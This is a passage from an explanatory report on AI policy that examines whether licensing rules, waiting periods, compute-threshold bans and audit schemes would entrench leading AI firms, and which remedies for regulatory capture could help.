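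Licensing delays hurt start-ups more than established companies. A start-up that spends $50 million a month on staff and computers would spend $300 million during a six-month review of its first model, with nothing to sell until the agency approved it. An established company could keep selling last year's model while it waited. Start-ups would have a better chance under a licensing law that set a firm deadline for decisions and required the agency to publish its tests in advance.

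Amodei's waiting period would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would help followers catch up. In the earlier example of a 90-day wait with no overlapping work, a follower that did not have to wait would gain about 1.3 generations a year on the leader. If it started a full generation behind, it would catch up in roughly nine months. It would then have to wait too, so overtaking the leader would be harder than catching up. The rule is therefore a poor way to protect a lead over domestic start-ups. Open-weight developers are an exception if they have to delay publication.

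A ban on superintelligence would stop the leading firms from building it, as well as their rivals. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, about 19 times its annualized revenue, which makes sense only if they expect sales to grow enormously. Under a ban, Anthropic would have to achieve that growth with systems that stayed below the legal limit. A ban therefore fits poorly with the theory that safety rules are meant to protect leading firms from competition. A company that wanted to use the law against its rivals would do better with a licensing requirement, since it could expect to receive a license itself.

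The ban could still protect the companies from new competitors. Under the MIRI draft treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models that took far more than 10^24 operations to train, while a newcomer could not legally train a comparable one. The Sanders-Casar pause would have much the same effect at 10^25 operations. Existing airlines benefited from a similar rule in 1938, when they received their certificates without having to prove that their service was needed.

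The value of this would depend on the models anyone can already download. A newcomer could still run an existing open-weight model and compete on price, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for a closed model if it could no longer improve. The leading companies would face less competition from new models, but they would probably earn less profit from their existing ones.

### Remedies for capture

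*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. It also criticizes several proposed remedies. According to a summary on the website Longterm Wiki, it finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. Wei and colleagues, whose interviewees worried more about weak rules than about barriers to entry, propose that governments and civil society have their own technical experts, money that does not come from industry, and stronger ethics rules for people who move between companies and government.

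Independent funding matters most for evaluators. The Illinois bill bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so the auditor has the same reason to please its client that Accenture has to please Anthropic. Legislators could let the Illinois agency appoint the auditors and pay them from the fees it will collect from large developers.

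The R Street Institute would leave much of the work to private organizations instead. It argues that competing providers of standards and assessments are harder to capture than a single agency, and that a provider giving unreliable assurances would lose credibility and customers. It mentions credit-rating agencies as a model. They are a poor example, because competition keeps evaluators reliable only if the people relying on the evaluations can choose who performs them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the competing agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

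To address conflicts of interest when officials move between companies and regulators, Wei and colleagues recommend conflict-of-interest reviews, AI training for government ethics offices, and better pay and working conditions for regulators. Without better pay, a long ban on later joining industry would discourage good candidates from entering government. An agency that employed 100 specialists at $500,000 each would spend $50 million a year. If five companies split that equally, each would owe $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold. Unless the largest companies pay most of the bill, a measure meant to prevent regulatory capture can make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

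Wei and colleagues also suggest independent review of new rules, public advocates, and consulting people outside the industry while officials are still deciding what a rule should cover. A start-up association could use that consultation to point out a threshold that would cover its members. Wei and colleagues have no remedy for companies that stall a regulator with procedural obstacles, or for officials who defer to executives because of their status, and they call for more research on both.

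Public computing could reduce both regulatory capture and barriers to entry. Wei and colleagues recommend public AI infrastructure so that academics and regulators can check companies' claims without asking them for access. SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would still have to fund the cluster. If it does, a small developer may be able to test an idea without renting chips from a company that also sells AI models.
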